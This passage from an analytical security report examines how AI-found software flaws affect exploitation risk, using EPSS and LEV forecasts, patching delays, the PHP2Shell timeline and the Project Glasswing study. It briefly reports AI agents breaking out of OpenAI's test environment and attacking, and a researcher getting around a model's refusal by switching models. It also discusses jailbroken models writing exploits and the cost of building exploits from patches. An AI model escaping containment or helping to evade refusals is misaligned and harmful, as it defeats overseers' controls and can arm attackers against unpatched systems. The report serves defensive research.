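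An outside test of version 4 had more mixed results. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, took each CVE's scores 30 days after publication, removed flaws that CISA had already listed, and selected the top 5% under each system. They then checked which flaws CISA listed over the next 180 days.

| CVEs published | Listed later by CISA | Picked by EPSS | Picked by CVSS | Missed by both |
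|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

In 2025, even the most favorable choice among the many CVEs tied at 9.8 would have raised the CVSS total only to 9. In early 2026, the choice among tied CVEs could have put either system ahead, so that result is weak evidence of which is better. The test also doesn't directly measure EPSS's accuracy, because EPSS forecasts any attempted attack within 30 days, while the test counts CISA listings within 180 days.

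Timing is a bigger problem for defenders, because a forecast made after a month comes too late for most of the flaws that CISA eventually lists. CISA had already listed 92 of the 2025 flaws by the time the test began, more than twice as many as it listed afterwards.

### What a score of 0.01 means

If EPSS scores are calibrated, meaning that attackers try to exploit about 1% of the flaws scored 0.01, the scores can be added up:

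expected number of attacked flaws = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

If a hundred flaws each have a score of 0.01, attackers will try to exploit one of them on average over the next 30 days. If attacks on the flaws are independent, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that attackers try none.

The forecast covers the whole world, so one expected attack means that sensors somewhere should record an attempt on one of the hundred flaws, not that a particular company will suffer a break-in. The score also does not measure harm, so an attempt on a hospital counts the same as one on an abandoned website.

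Jacobs and colleagues found that EPSS version 3 was well calibrated overall. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. Low scores are easier to get when attacks are rare. Sensors recorded exploitation attempts on almost 8,000 of about 192,000 CVEs that month, so giving every CVE a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04, which is still much worse than EPSS.

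EPSS scores can be well calibrated across all CVEs but not within a smaller group. Suppose a jailbroken model finds 1,000 flaws that later receive CVE numbers and EPSS scores of 0.01 each. These scores imply that attackers will try to exploit about ten of the flaws. But if the flaws are harder to exploit than others with the same vendor and description, the real number might be two. Checking this would require adding up the scores of AI-found flaws and comparing the total with the number of those flaws that sensors detected attackers trying to exploit.

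### Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities

A low monthly chance can become substantial over several years. Mell and Spring, in a 2025 proposal published by NIST, combine successive EPSS scores to estimate whether sensors have ever recorded an attack on a flaw. They call the result Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV). Their formula divides the time since a CVE's first score into 30-day windows:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − w₁s₁) × (1 − w₂s₂) × … × (1 − wₙsₙ)

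Here, s is the EPSS score on the first day of each window, and w is 1 for a full window. If the last window has lasted only 21 days, its w is 21/30. Each bracket is the chance of no recorded attack in one window, so the product is the chance of no recorded attack in any window.

Mell and Spring illustrate the formula with a flaw in SupportCandy, a WordPress plugin. Its EPSS score never exceeded 0.16 at the start of a window, but combining the scores from 20 windows gave a probability of 0.70 that it had been exploited. A security team that looked only at the current score of 0.08 would have missed this.

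LEV is mainly useful for finding flaws with a high LEV that are missing from a KEV catalogue and for estimating how many exploited flaws a catalogue should contain. It cannot replace a catalogue, because even with a threshold as low as 0.1, it selected less than 60% of the flaws on CISA's list. Several hundred CVEs had an LEV close to 1, and many of them were not on the KEV lists tested.

Mell and Spring say the margin of error is unknown because they lacked the attack data to measure it. They also warn that the formula could amplify small errors if the windows are not independent. For example, suppose a flaw has an EPSS score of 0.01 every month for two years, but the correct score is 0.001. The formula gives 21% instead of 2% because it counts the same error 24 times.

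They call LEV a lower bound, reasoning that a past attack makes another more likely and EPSS largely ignores past attacks. This is doubtful, because the formula should use each month's chance of a first attack. Suppose 100 similar flaws all score 0.10 every month, and attackers use the same ten each time. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but the formula gives each flaw a 72% chance of having been attacked after a year, when the average should be 10%. The sensor data suggest that such repetition is common, since almost 8,000 flaws had recorded attempts in December 2022 alone, out of 12,243 over six and a half years.

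For a flaw that AI has just found, LEV adds almost nothing, because the flaw has no history of scores.

### Why the forecasts fit AI finds badly

A flaw that an attacker finds with a jailbroken model and keeps secret has no CVE number, so EPSS cannot score it and CISA cannot list it. The first version of EPSS was simple enough for a company to score its own undisclosed flaws in a spreadsheet, but EPSS's developers chose to base later versions on centrally collected data about published CVEs.

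Even after disclosure, vulnerabilities found by AI take time to be published as CVEs. By mid-2026, Garrity had traced only 126 published CVEs to the more than 23,000 findings that Anthropic had reported. Attackers had exploited one of the 126, which is almost no evidence about the findings that were still private.

A flaw's score reflects how attackers behaved in the past. Version 3's developers trained it on one year of data. Flaws with no public exploit have usually been a poor choice for attackers, because writing an exploit takes skilled labour. If an AI model can write exploits cheaply, more of these flaws become worth attacking. The forecasts would reflect this change only after sensors had recorded it and the developers had retrained the forecasting model.

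Small changes in the chance of attack could matter because there are so many low-scoring flaws. If 250,000 CVEs each had a 0.1% chance of being attacked in a given month, attackers would use about 250 of them. If cheaper exploits raised the chance to 0.3%, they would use about 750, although each flaw would still look safe on its own.

AI also directly affects the exploit-code data used in forecasts. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for CVEs from 2025, and much of the growth over the previous year came from AI-generated code, some of which did not work. According to *FORGE* (2026), a paper on automated exploitation, EPSS has treated the existence of exploit code as a warning sign without checking that the code works. Code that does not work could therefore raise a vulnerability's score. Version 5 of EPSS may handle this better, but outsiders cannot easily check because FIRST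 does not publish the model's code or underlying data (*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, 2025).

Assuming that a vulnerability is safe because it has no public exploit may be more dangerous than assuming that a public exploit will be used. About a third of the 2025 CVEs that VulnCheck linked to ransomware still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so criminals had working exploits that the public did not. AI could make private exploits more common.

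Jacobs and colleagues warned in 2023 that if defenders patch only high-scoring flaws, attackers might switch to low-scoring ones. They knew of no evidence that this was happening, but switching would be easier if exploits took less work to develop.

### Whether attackers need more flaws

Murphy and Stone argue that attackers already have more flaws than they can exploit, which counts against a sudden rise in attacks. Mosk similarly suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the disclosed flaws that promise the best return. On this view, thousands of extra finds would mostly add to the flaws that attackers never exploit.

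VulnCheck's records fit this argument. Attackers exploited about 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to the 196 and 194 that Garrity gives for 2024 and 2025, despite the surge in new CVEs. After Project Glasswing began, EPSS scores implied more attacks on the participating firms' products, but Mosk found no such rise in the catalogues.

But a flat count does not prove that attackers are at their limit. The people who confirm attacks also have limited time, so the records could stay flat even if attacks rose. VulnCheck's data end in June 2026, two months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits.

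The argument also depends on what limits attackers' capacity. A jailbreak that gets a model to write working exploits would make up for a shortage of exploit writers, but not for a shortage of time to move through a victim's network and extort payment. The evidence so far does not show which shortage matters more, and the answer probably differs between groups.

EPSS scores could help show whether better models are changing which flaws attackers use or only increasing the number of attacks. If exploit writing has been the main constraint, attackers with better models should begin to use flaws that previously were not worth the effort. The average EPSS score of newly attacked flaws, measured the day before the first recorded attack, should then fall. If the average stays the same while the number of attacks rises, attackers are probably doing more of what they already did.

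### Confirmed attacks and the role of AI

The 14 exploited flaws in Garrity's count are the largest set of confirmed cases. He identified them by combining his own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic with the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative's list of flaws found with AI, then checking the result against VulnCheck's catalogue. The affected products include Microsoft Windows, the Linux kernel, the publishing system Ghost and products from the remote-access supplier BeyondTrust. VulnCheck's canaries recorded attacks using four of the flaws, including the one credited to Anthropic, CVE-2026-26980.

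The evidence of AI's role is the credit for finding and disclosing the flaw. It shows that AI helped a researcher, but not that an attacker used AI. This matters for uplift because someone who exploits a flaw after disclosure may have learned of it from the public report. Garrity does not separate flaws exploited before disclosure from those exploited afterwards.

Attackers can also benefit from a defender's use of AI. The attackers who used Copy Fail did not need AI of their own, because Theori had already published a working exploit. Those who tried to exploit the October 2026 PHP flaw may have relied on the leak in the same way.

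In July 2026, AI agents carried out the attack themselves when they broke out of OpenAI's test environment. AI's role is in little doubt because OpenAI was running the agents. But no criminal directed them, so the incident shows what agents can do rather than how much they help human attackers.

AI's role in criminal attacks is harder to establish. The plan for mass exploitation that Google discovered in May 2026 is closer to the threat that worries governments, but a plan is weaker evidence of harm than a completed attack. Reports that Russian criminals used jailbroken models in their operations do not by themselves show that a model found the flaw or wrote the exploit, since it might have translated messages or sorted stolen files.

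CISA's three criteria don't cover how an attacker made an exploit, so researchers cannot use its catalogue to count exploits written with AI. Investigators would need other evidence, such as prompts found on a seized computer or records from the company that runs the model. The style of the code is weaker evidence, because criminals can edit what a model writes and programmers can copy a model's style. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines leave no records with the developers. Confirmed cases will therefore tend to involve commercial models, even if criminals switch to open ones.

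## How long systems stay unpatched

An exploit works only against systems that still have the flaw, so the number an attacker can reach depends on how many owners have installed the fix by the time he gets the exploit. A jailbroken model can give it to him sooner, even if he would have had it a month later without the model. Measuring the uplift from getting it sooner requires knowing how quickly defenders patch.

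### The four parts of the exposure window

Different people control each part of the exposure window.

| Part | Who controls its length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery to report | The finder | The software's maintainers learn of the flaw |
| Report to fix | The maintainers | They have a fix that works |
| Fix to release | The maintainers and distributors | Users can get the fix |
| Release to installation | The owner of each system | The fixed version is running |

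A researcher who wants a flaw fixed usually reports it soon after finding it. If an attacker finds it first, it goes unreported until somebody else notices it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study by Bilge and Dumitras, who searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. Those attacks had gone on for 312 days on average, and the longest lasted 30 months.

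Most figures for the time from report to fix predate current AI models. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) reviews earlier studies, one of which found an average of 11 days for packages on npm, the main library of JavaScript code. Another examined 1,396 reports about Python packages and found that in about 41% of them, the fix came only after public disclosure, with a median delay of two months.

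AI tools have since added to the queue. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026, according to Willison (2026). About three quarters of them contained something that needed attention. The PostgreSQL database project released its yearly version two months late, mainly because of flaws people had reported with AI. Large companies seem to have coped better, since Mosk found that those with early access to Mythos Preview fixed flaws as quickly as before.

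Open-source developers often write a fix in public, so attackers can read it before most users can install it. Copy Fail's fix was in the Linux kernel's public code for four weeks before Theori published the flaw. When several products share the same flawed code, their makers release patches at different times. Nappa and colleagues found a median gap of 11 days between these releases and a maximum of 118. An attacker can study the first patch and use what it reveals to attack the products that are still unpatched.

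Delays in assigning CVE numbers can also slow the installation of fixes. Rclone's maintainer says that GitHub, which assigns the numbers for many open-source projects, used to take two or three days to assign one and now takes three to four weeks. He therefore releases fixes without one, and a company whose scanner searches for CVE numbers may not realise that the update is urgent.

The last part is often the longest. Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* that the credit-rating firm found known exploited flaws take a median of 87 days to patch. Sultan (2026) reports in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* that, according to Verizon, organisations had completely fixed just 26% of the flaws from CISA's catalogue found on their systems, and fixing took longer than before.

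The two results are hard to reconcile. If owners fix only 26% of flaws during a study, the median time to fix is longer than the study. Moody's may have counted only the flaws that owners fixed, or Verizon may count a flaw as fixed only when the last affected machine has the patch.

The age of a backlog is an even poorer guide to patching speed. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports data from the security firm Detectify on 1,293 companies, where 86% to 97% of open critical and high-severity flaws had been open for more than 90 days. A company that gets 100 new flaws a day, fixes 90 of them in five days and takes 1,000 days to fix the other ten would have about 450 of the quickly fixed flaws and 10,000 of the slowly fixed ones open at any moment. About 87% of its open flaws would be more than 90 days old, even though it fixes most flaws within a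 week. Flaws left open that long are useful to attackers, but their share of the backlog does not show how long an ordinary patch takes.

### The PHP flaws of 2026

The dates for the two PHP flaws that leaked in October 2026, together called PHP2Shell, are unusually well documented. The flaws let an attacker without an account run code on a web server, and by some estimates PHP runs on more than 70% of websites. Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, found the first flaw using its own AI tool with Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol.

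| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Wiz's discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | The security firm Calif reports the flaws to PHP | −8 |
| 19 August | Wiz finds the first flaw | 0 |
| 24 August | Wiz reports to PHP | 5 |
| 21 September | PHP acknowledges Wiz's reports and begins a coordinated fix | 33 |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws | 59 |
| 20 October | The CVE numbers leak | 62 |
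| 21 October | PHP releases the patches | 63 |
| 27 October | The press reports the first apparently successful attack | 69 |

By Wiz's dates, 5 of the 63 days before the patch were due to the finder and 58 to PHP. But Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that PHP had known about the first flaw since an outside audit raised it in 2024. Work on it stalled repeatedly because PHP's engineers couldn't agree on a repair that wouldn't break other software, and because nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code. It became the top priority only after Calif's report made the full impact clear.

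The leak unfolded over about a day. At around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the two CVE numbers began to circulate on forums and social media without technical details. PHP announced the coming release at 19:30. At about 20:00, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and copies spread after the company deleted it. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the company's honeypots (decoy servers) received the first request resembling an exploit at 21:57. Early the next day, hours before the official release at 14:00, the software distributor Chainguard published versions containing the fix, which attackers could then study. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the official release.

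Most of the early exploit code probably didn't work. The PHP Foundation checked several samples circulating on the evening of 20 October and found that none worked. Defenders also had poor information. Daubois (2026) writes in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details owners needed to decide what to do.

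The leak of 20 October cannot explain the attempt that Amazon recorded three days earlier. Distributors received the patch in advance, so someone may have passed on the details privately. An attacker may also have found the flaw independently, as Calif, Wiz, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits all had. Or the attempt may have been a researcher's test. The public record doesn't show which of these happened.

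### Time to exploit

Time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure and its first known exploitation:

time to exploit = date of first known exploitation − date of disclosure

Time to exploit, measured from the release of a patch, is negative if attacks begin before the release. For the PHP flaws, it is about minus four days if the attempt reported by Amazon counts, and minus 16 hours if the honeypot request reported by OffSeq does. If only a successful attack counts, it is about six days, because Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, dates the report of one to 27 October. That attack was on a honeypot run by the AI company Perplexity, so an earlier break-in on a real server could have gone unnoticed.

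Some studies instead use the publication date of exploit code. Householder and colleagues followed 75,807 CVEs and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them, or 4%. For those CVEs, the median time to publication was 2 days, but a minority of exploits appeared very late, which raised the mean to 91 days.

Charrier and Weiner tracked 138 flaws that were disclosed in 2023 and exploited in actual attacks, and reported an average of five days to exploitation. They consider this conservative because companies rarely publish the date of the first attack, or give only the month or quarter. The security company Rapid7 reported an average of three days for the third quarter of 2026, based on 43 flaws of high or critical severity. In that sample, 71% of the exploitation happened within a week of disclosure (Sugue, 2026, *Rapid7 warns of three-day gap before attacks exploit flaws*).

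The fall from five days to three could reflect AI speeding up attackers, but the comparison is weak. The samples differ in size and severity, and how each one treats old flaws could matter more than any real change. If just one of Rapid7's 43 flaws had been a year old when attackers first used it, the average would have risen by more than eight days (365 ÷ 43). In VulnCheck's data, 30% of newly listed flaws were at least a year old, so Rapid7 presumably leaves such flaws out. Lbath and colleagues saw no noticeable change in the interval by November 2026. Rapid7 reports that human operators still drive most of the attacks it tracks and that attackers have been slow to adopt AI agents.

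### Flaws already under attack at disclosure

Of the 138 flaws in Charrier and Weiner's study, 97 were zero-days. If each of these counts as taking zero days to exploit, the overall median is zero, whether attackers take two days or two years to exploit the other 41. A model that turned patches into exploits ten times faster would therefore not change the median.

The median time from disclosure to exploitation can also rise because attackers have fewer zero-days, even if they exploit published flaws as quickly as before. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws, six before disclosure (counted as zero days) and four 20 days after it. The median is zero. If defenders find and fix four of the six zero-days before anyone attacks, six exploited flaws remain and the median rises to 20 days.

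*Zero Day Attacks* (2026), a study of 937 zero-days by Jibunoh and colleagues, reports that they stayed unfixed for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34.2, with a range from 1 day to 834. But in the largest of its three databases, 71.3% of the flaws got a patch on the same day, so the median for that database must be zero. The nine-day figure probably covers only flaws that went unpatched for at least a day, so it is a fair description of the slow cases but not of the usual one.

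Analysts could avoid much of this by reporting two measures. The first is the share of flaws already under attack at disclosure. The second is the share of all other flaws, including those never attacked, that attackers had used within 7, 30 and 90 days. If attackers built exploits faster, the 7-day share would rise.

### How much a head start is worth

Suppose that half of the remaining unpatched systems get the patch every 30 days. The share still unpatched after t days is

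share unpatched = 0.5^(t/30)

A model can provide uplift just by speeding up exploit development, even if the flaw is already public and the resulting exploit is the same. About 89% of systems are still unpatched on day 5, compared with 25% on day 60. An attacker who needs 60 days to write an exploit without a model and 5 days with one would therefore have 3.6 times as many targets with the model.

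The size of the gain depends on how owners patch. The second row uses Moody's median of 87 days. The third is for a case where half of the systems never get a patch, which is roughly what Cisco's security researchers expected for vulnerable PHP servers.

| Patching pattern | Unpatched on day 5 | Unpatched on day 60 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the rest every 30 days | 89% | 25% | 3.6 |
| Half of the rest every 87 days | 96% | 62% | 1.5 |
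| Half never, and half of the rest every 30 days | 95% | 63% | 1.5 |

Slow patching increases total damage but reduces the uplift from attacking sooner, because late attackers still find plenty of victims. A head start helps most against owners who patch within weeks, since they are exposed to attackers who need five days but not to those who need two months.

Murphy and Stone worry most about what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and patch slowly. Many have escaped attack because attackers had too little to gain from targeting them. Faster exploits change little for these organisations, but cheaper attacks could put them at much greater risk by making them profitable targets.

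The gain also depends on when the attacker would otherwise have got an exploit. Two flaws in WordPress, software that runs hundreds of millions of websites, became public on 17 July 2026, and Tenable reports that exploit code appeared within hours. An attacker who could wait for that code gains at most a day from a private model. On the 30-day pattern, a day's head start is worth about two percentage points. Nobody publishes an exploit for the great majority of flaws, and the gain could be much larger for those worth attacking.

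With automatic updates, the time systems stay unpatched can be measured in hours. WordPress pushed the July fix to affected sites without waiting for their owners to act. If half of the remaining unpatched sites updated every 12 hours, 71% would still be unpatched after six hours and less than 2% after three days. Patching this fast would remove nearly all the value of an exploit that takes days to develop, but an attacker whose model produces one overnight could still reach many sites.

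### Exploits built from patches

A patch shows which code was wrong, so a skilled reader can often work out the flaw from it. ExploitBench is the closest thing to a controlled test of this with AI. In it, Mythos Preview had the patches and exploited 18 of 41 Chrome flaws for about $1,400 each. But the researchers had picked old flaws, and no owner was trying to install the patch before the exploit was ready.

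Field reports give shorter times but weaker evidence. Willison describes a case from August 2026 involving Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. Developers shared a fix for discussion, which normally takes a few days. Within about ten minutes, a website running the software received probes for the same kind of flaw. Madhavapeddy took this as a sign that automated systems were reading public code. He then showed that his own AI agents could find a flaw from a slight hint, though he had to switch to DeepSeek V4 Pro when Claude Fable refused.

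Automated scanners send common probes to public websites all the time, so a probe that arrives ten minutes after a fix could be a coincidence. Madhavapeddy's experiment is better evidence that the work is feasible. It is also relevant to the baseline, because he got around Fable's refusal by using another model instead of jailbreaking Fable.

The WordPress case suggests that searching for flaws has become cheap. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that its researchers found the flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in about ten hours, for about $25 of computing. They had no patch, so someone with the patch should need less time and computing. Neither figure includes choosing the target or building a reliable attack.

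Building the exploit can still take days, even with help. Calif's team worked with AI to find a flaw in the messaging app WeChat and write a first exploit in about two days, then spent another week turning it into a worm that spreads by itself. For the PHP flaws, the first confirmed success came a week after the leak, despite worldwide attention and a public video. Attackers may have succeeded earlier without anyone noticing, but the delay suggests that a hint is not always enough to build an exploit quickly.

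A jailbreak that speeds up this step would matter most in the first days after a patch. Under the 30-day pattern, if a jailbroken model cuts the time from patch to exploit from ten days to two, the share of systems still unpatched when the exploit is ready rises from 79% to 95%. Cutting the time from two days to two hours raises that share only from 95% to almost 100%.

### What the measurements miss

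The figures on patch installation cover only systems that someone has checked. Detectify can measure only the companies it has data on, and Verizon's 26% covers only flaws that someone had detected. Organisations that never scan their systems are missing from these figures, and they probably patch more slowly than the rest. Mosk's records show when a supplier released a fix but not whether anyone installed it.

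According to Greig, a count found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15%, disclosed a version that no longer receives fixes, and 85,000 disclosed the newest version available before the emergency patches. The count did not establish which addresses were vulnerable, and it missed PHP on servers that hide it or sit inside company networks. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) adds that operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patched package and how to check that it was in place.

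An unpatched system is not always exposed, though. The security firm Wordfence released a firewall rule on the day of the WordPress patch (Wordfence, *wp2shell Aftermath*, 2026). Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the PHP release. A count of missing patches would include these systems even where attackers could no longer reach the flaw.

The opposite error, assuming that a patched system is safe, is more dangerous. A patch closes the hole but does not remove an attacker who has already used it to install another way in. If an attacker got in on day 5 and the owner patched on day 30, the system is recorded as patched from then on, even though the attacker may still control it.

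## Project Glasswing as a natural experiment

The field records cannot separate the effect of a stronger model from the effects of other changes in 2026, such as better tools and more people searching for flaws. The cleanest test would be to give the model to randomly chosen software companies and compare them with the rest. Nobody has done that, but Anthropic created something similar in April 2026, when it launched Project Glasswing. It let a group of large US organisations search their code with Claude Mythos Preview and did not release the model to the public.

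### Who had the model

On 7 April, Anthropic named twelve launch partners, including itself, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation. IBM joined in May. Many partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement, so the experiment began in March.

Chinese and Russian companies could not join. Anthropic does not offer its services in either country, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. Independent bug hunters had no access either, but they could use public models.

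It is less clear which other Western companies had the model. Anthropic gave it to more than 40 further organisations at launch without naming them, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June. Because of this uncertainty, Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used Chinese firms as the main comparison group in his November 2026 study.

### How the comparison works

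Mosk's method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group that received something with the change in a group that did not. The second group shows what would probably have happened to the first group anyway. For growth rates, the calculation is a division:

effect = (after ÷ before, firms with the model) ÷ (after ÷ before, firms without it)

In the study, the average Glasswing firm disclosed 29 flaws a month in the six months before the launch and 116 a month in the six months after it, 4.0 times as many. The Chinese firms together went from 157 a month to 193, 1.23 times as many. As a rough estimate, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 3.2 times (4.0 / 1.23) as many flaws as they would have if their disclosures had grown at the same rate as the Chinese firms'.

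The method assumes only that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the model, not that they are alike. Nobody can prove this, but Mosk checked whether it was plausible. He found no significant difference in trends before the partners got access, and no effect when he repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier.

His main sample consists of 13 Glasswing firms and 267 Chinese firms, with monthly vulnerability counts from October 2025 to September 2026. The counts include both CVEs and flaws that appear only in China's national vulnerability database.

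### How much disclosures rose

Mosk's main estimate is a rise of about 120%, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month. It is lower than the rough calculation because it averages the firms' growth rates, so JPMorganChase, which disclosed no flaws, counts as much as Microsoft. Google and Microsoft accounted for about 70% of the extra flaws. The 120% figure is the growth for a typical firm, but growth in the total matters more to attackers, who can choose among all the flaws.

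The estimate also depends on the comparison.

| Comparison | Period ends | Estimated rise in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms, average of the firms' growth rates | September 2026 | 120% |
| 267 Chinese firms, growth in the total number of flaws | September 2026 | 210% |
| 27 Chinese technology firms only | September 2026 | 90% |
| 267 Chinese firms, with the effect of Claude Opus 4.6 separated out | September 2026 | 63% |
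| 26 large non-Chinese firms | May 2026 | 40% |

The fourth estimate is the most relevant to marginal risk because it separates what the restricted model, Mythos Preview, added from the effect of Opus 4.6, a public model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but Chinese firms could not use it. The margin of error is wide, from 3% to 158%. The Glasswing firms also received free use of Mythos Preview, so the estimate covers the whole programme rather than the model alone.

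The 26 firms in the last comparison include Oracle, Adobe and Intel, which could use public American models. The comparison ends in May because some of the firms may have joined Glasswing in June. At least one already had access to the model, since Anthropic reported on 22 May that its partner Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs. Cloudflare published no CVEs in April or May, so it hardly affected the result, but other firms in the group may also have had access. If so, the 40% figure is too low.

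The Chinese comparison may be biased in the other direction. VulDB, a private database that assigns many of the CVE numbers for Chinese products, issued 172 of them in April 2026 and 18 in July. This drop had nothing to do with Mythos, but it made the Glasswing firms' growth look larger.

Anthropic also picked the firms, and there are only 13 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the headline estimate runs from 46% to 229%. No single firm explains the result, however. When Mosk left out each firm in turn, the estimate stayed between 100% and 139%.

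The increase included high-impact flaws, which do more damage than the median flaw. These rose about two and a half times, or by about 23 per firm each month. Mosk also found about the same increase in flaws that a crash or another automatic test can confirm as in flaws that require an understanding of what the software is supposed to do.

### Who found the extra flaws, and who fixed them

The firms' own teams published about 4 flaws per firm each month before they had access to the model and 32 afterwards. This increase is strong evidence that the model helped, but it accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Reports from outsiders contributed more, tripling from 18 to 54. The remaining flaws had no named finder.

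Some of these outsiders had access to Mythos, because a Google researcher who finds a flaw in Apple's software counts as an outsider. However, most of the rise in outside reports came from people who had no recorded credit for a flaw in 2024. Some of them were probably using public AI tools on well-known software, and to that extent the headline estimate attributes to Mythos flaws that were found with other tools.

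Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found flaws in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code, and they were no more likely to stop reporting. The effect per person was small, at about one fewer Glasswing flaw every two years for each specialist, and part of the decline may have begun in 2025. If the shift is real, firms without the model also benefited, because more people searched their code.

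To see whether the extra flaws slowed fixing, Mosk used reports from Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which passes the flaws researchers find to suppliers and records when they arrive. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% at the Glasswing firms. But the records include only fixed and disclosed flaws, so they would not show a growing backlog of unfixed ones.

Open-source projects had much more trouble keeping up. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or 12%. Bruce Schneier had already found the low number of patches suspicious in June, and his *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) criticised the company for withholding details. In May, Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number: most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for a fix, some patches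 appear without an announcement, and maintainers were overloaded, with some asking the company to send fewer reports. By November, the first reason no longer applied to flaws reported before August.

### Whether attackers used the extra flaws

More disclosures could mean more attacks on systems whose owners are slow to patch. Mosk used the CISA and VulnCheck catalogues to date the first known attack on each flaw. The table shows, in percentage points, how the share of flaws that were exploited changed at the Glasswing firms relative to each comparison group.

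| Share of Glasswing firms' flaws | Relative to Chinese firms | Relative to 26 non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month | −0.9, from 1.4% | −0.6, from 1.6% (within the margin of error) |
| Exploited within three months | −0.8, from 1.7% (within the margin of error) | −1.2, from 1.9% |
| Already under attack at disclosure | −0.8, from 1.2% | −0.9, from 1.4% |

These shares can fall even if attackers exploit as many flaws as before. Before the launch, the 13 firms together published about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them (1.7%) within three months. If the firms publish two thirds more flaws, about 630 a month, and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 1.0%. Mosk attributes the lower share to the larger number of published flaws. He found no change in the number of exploited flaws and calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than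 established".

Dilution of this size would cut the share by 40%. The estimated cut over three months, relative to the 26 firms, is about 66%. The rest corresponds to a fall of about a third in the number of exploited flaws, but the margin of error runs from a 68% fall to a 38% rise.

The finding that the number did not change rests on weak evidence. Too few Chinese flaws had known attacks for a reliable count, so Mosk used only the 26 firms for comparison, and only flaws published up to May. That period includes two months of official access and ends before most of the surge in disclosures. For attacks that began after disclosure, the kind that extra publicity might cause, the margin of error runs from a fall of 78% to a rise of 190%.

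Another weakness of the comparison with Chinese firms is that evidence of attacks on their products arrives late. Among exploited flaws, the first evidence typically appeared on the day of publication for Glasswing firms, but 175 days after publication for Chinese firms. Over the main study period, only eight flaws in Chinese firms' products had evidence of attacks within three months, compared with 59 for Glasswing firms.

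The rise in attacks that EPSS scores implied was too small to detect. Mosk expected more attacks than the catalogues show because the added flaws had EPSS scores about as high as earlier ones. But Glasswing flaws had an average score of only about 0.16% roughly a month after publication. At that rate, his estimate of 470 extra flaws a month adds less than one attacked flaw over the next 30 days (470 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.75).

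Public exploit code increased under both comparisons. Relative to the 26 firms, the share of flaws with public code barely changed, so the number of such flaws rose by about two thirds. Relative to the Chinese firms, public code grew more slowly than disclosures. The catalogues show no clear sign that attackers used more of this code.

### Whether defenders got there first

Glasswing was intended to help defenders find flaws before attackers did. If that had happened, the number of zero-days in the firms' products should have fallen, since attackers would have had fewer secret flaws to use. The share of flaws under attack at disclosure did fall, but this is weak evidence that defenders got ahead. Companies often learn of a zero-day because they detect an attack, whereas a flaw found by scanning code is usually not under attack. Disclosing thousands of scanned flaws therefore lowers the share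 even if attackers exploit as many flaws as before.

The number of zero-days did not change noticeably. Mosk points out that those exploited between April and September were largely developed before the launch, so any benefit should appear later. The Glasswing firms also have only about four zero-days a month. Over six months, the total could vary by chance from about 14 to 34, so a fall of less than about 40% would be hard to detect.

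### The finds that nobody has disclosed

Epoch AI (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs published by 21 large suppliers and open-source projects. The total was about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before the Mythos announcement. An earlier version of the analysis put the June total at more than 3.5 times the old record, but Epoch AI has since revised the older figures upwards, which lowers the ratio to slightly over three.

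This count covers more organisations than Mosk's 13 firms, but without a comparison group it can't show how much of the surge in disclosures came from Mythos. Epoch AI suggests that greater interest in finding bugs explains part of the surge. OpenAI also started a similar programme for trusted partners on 7 May.

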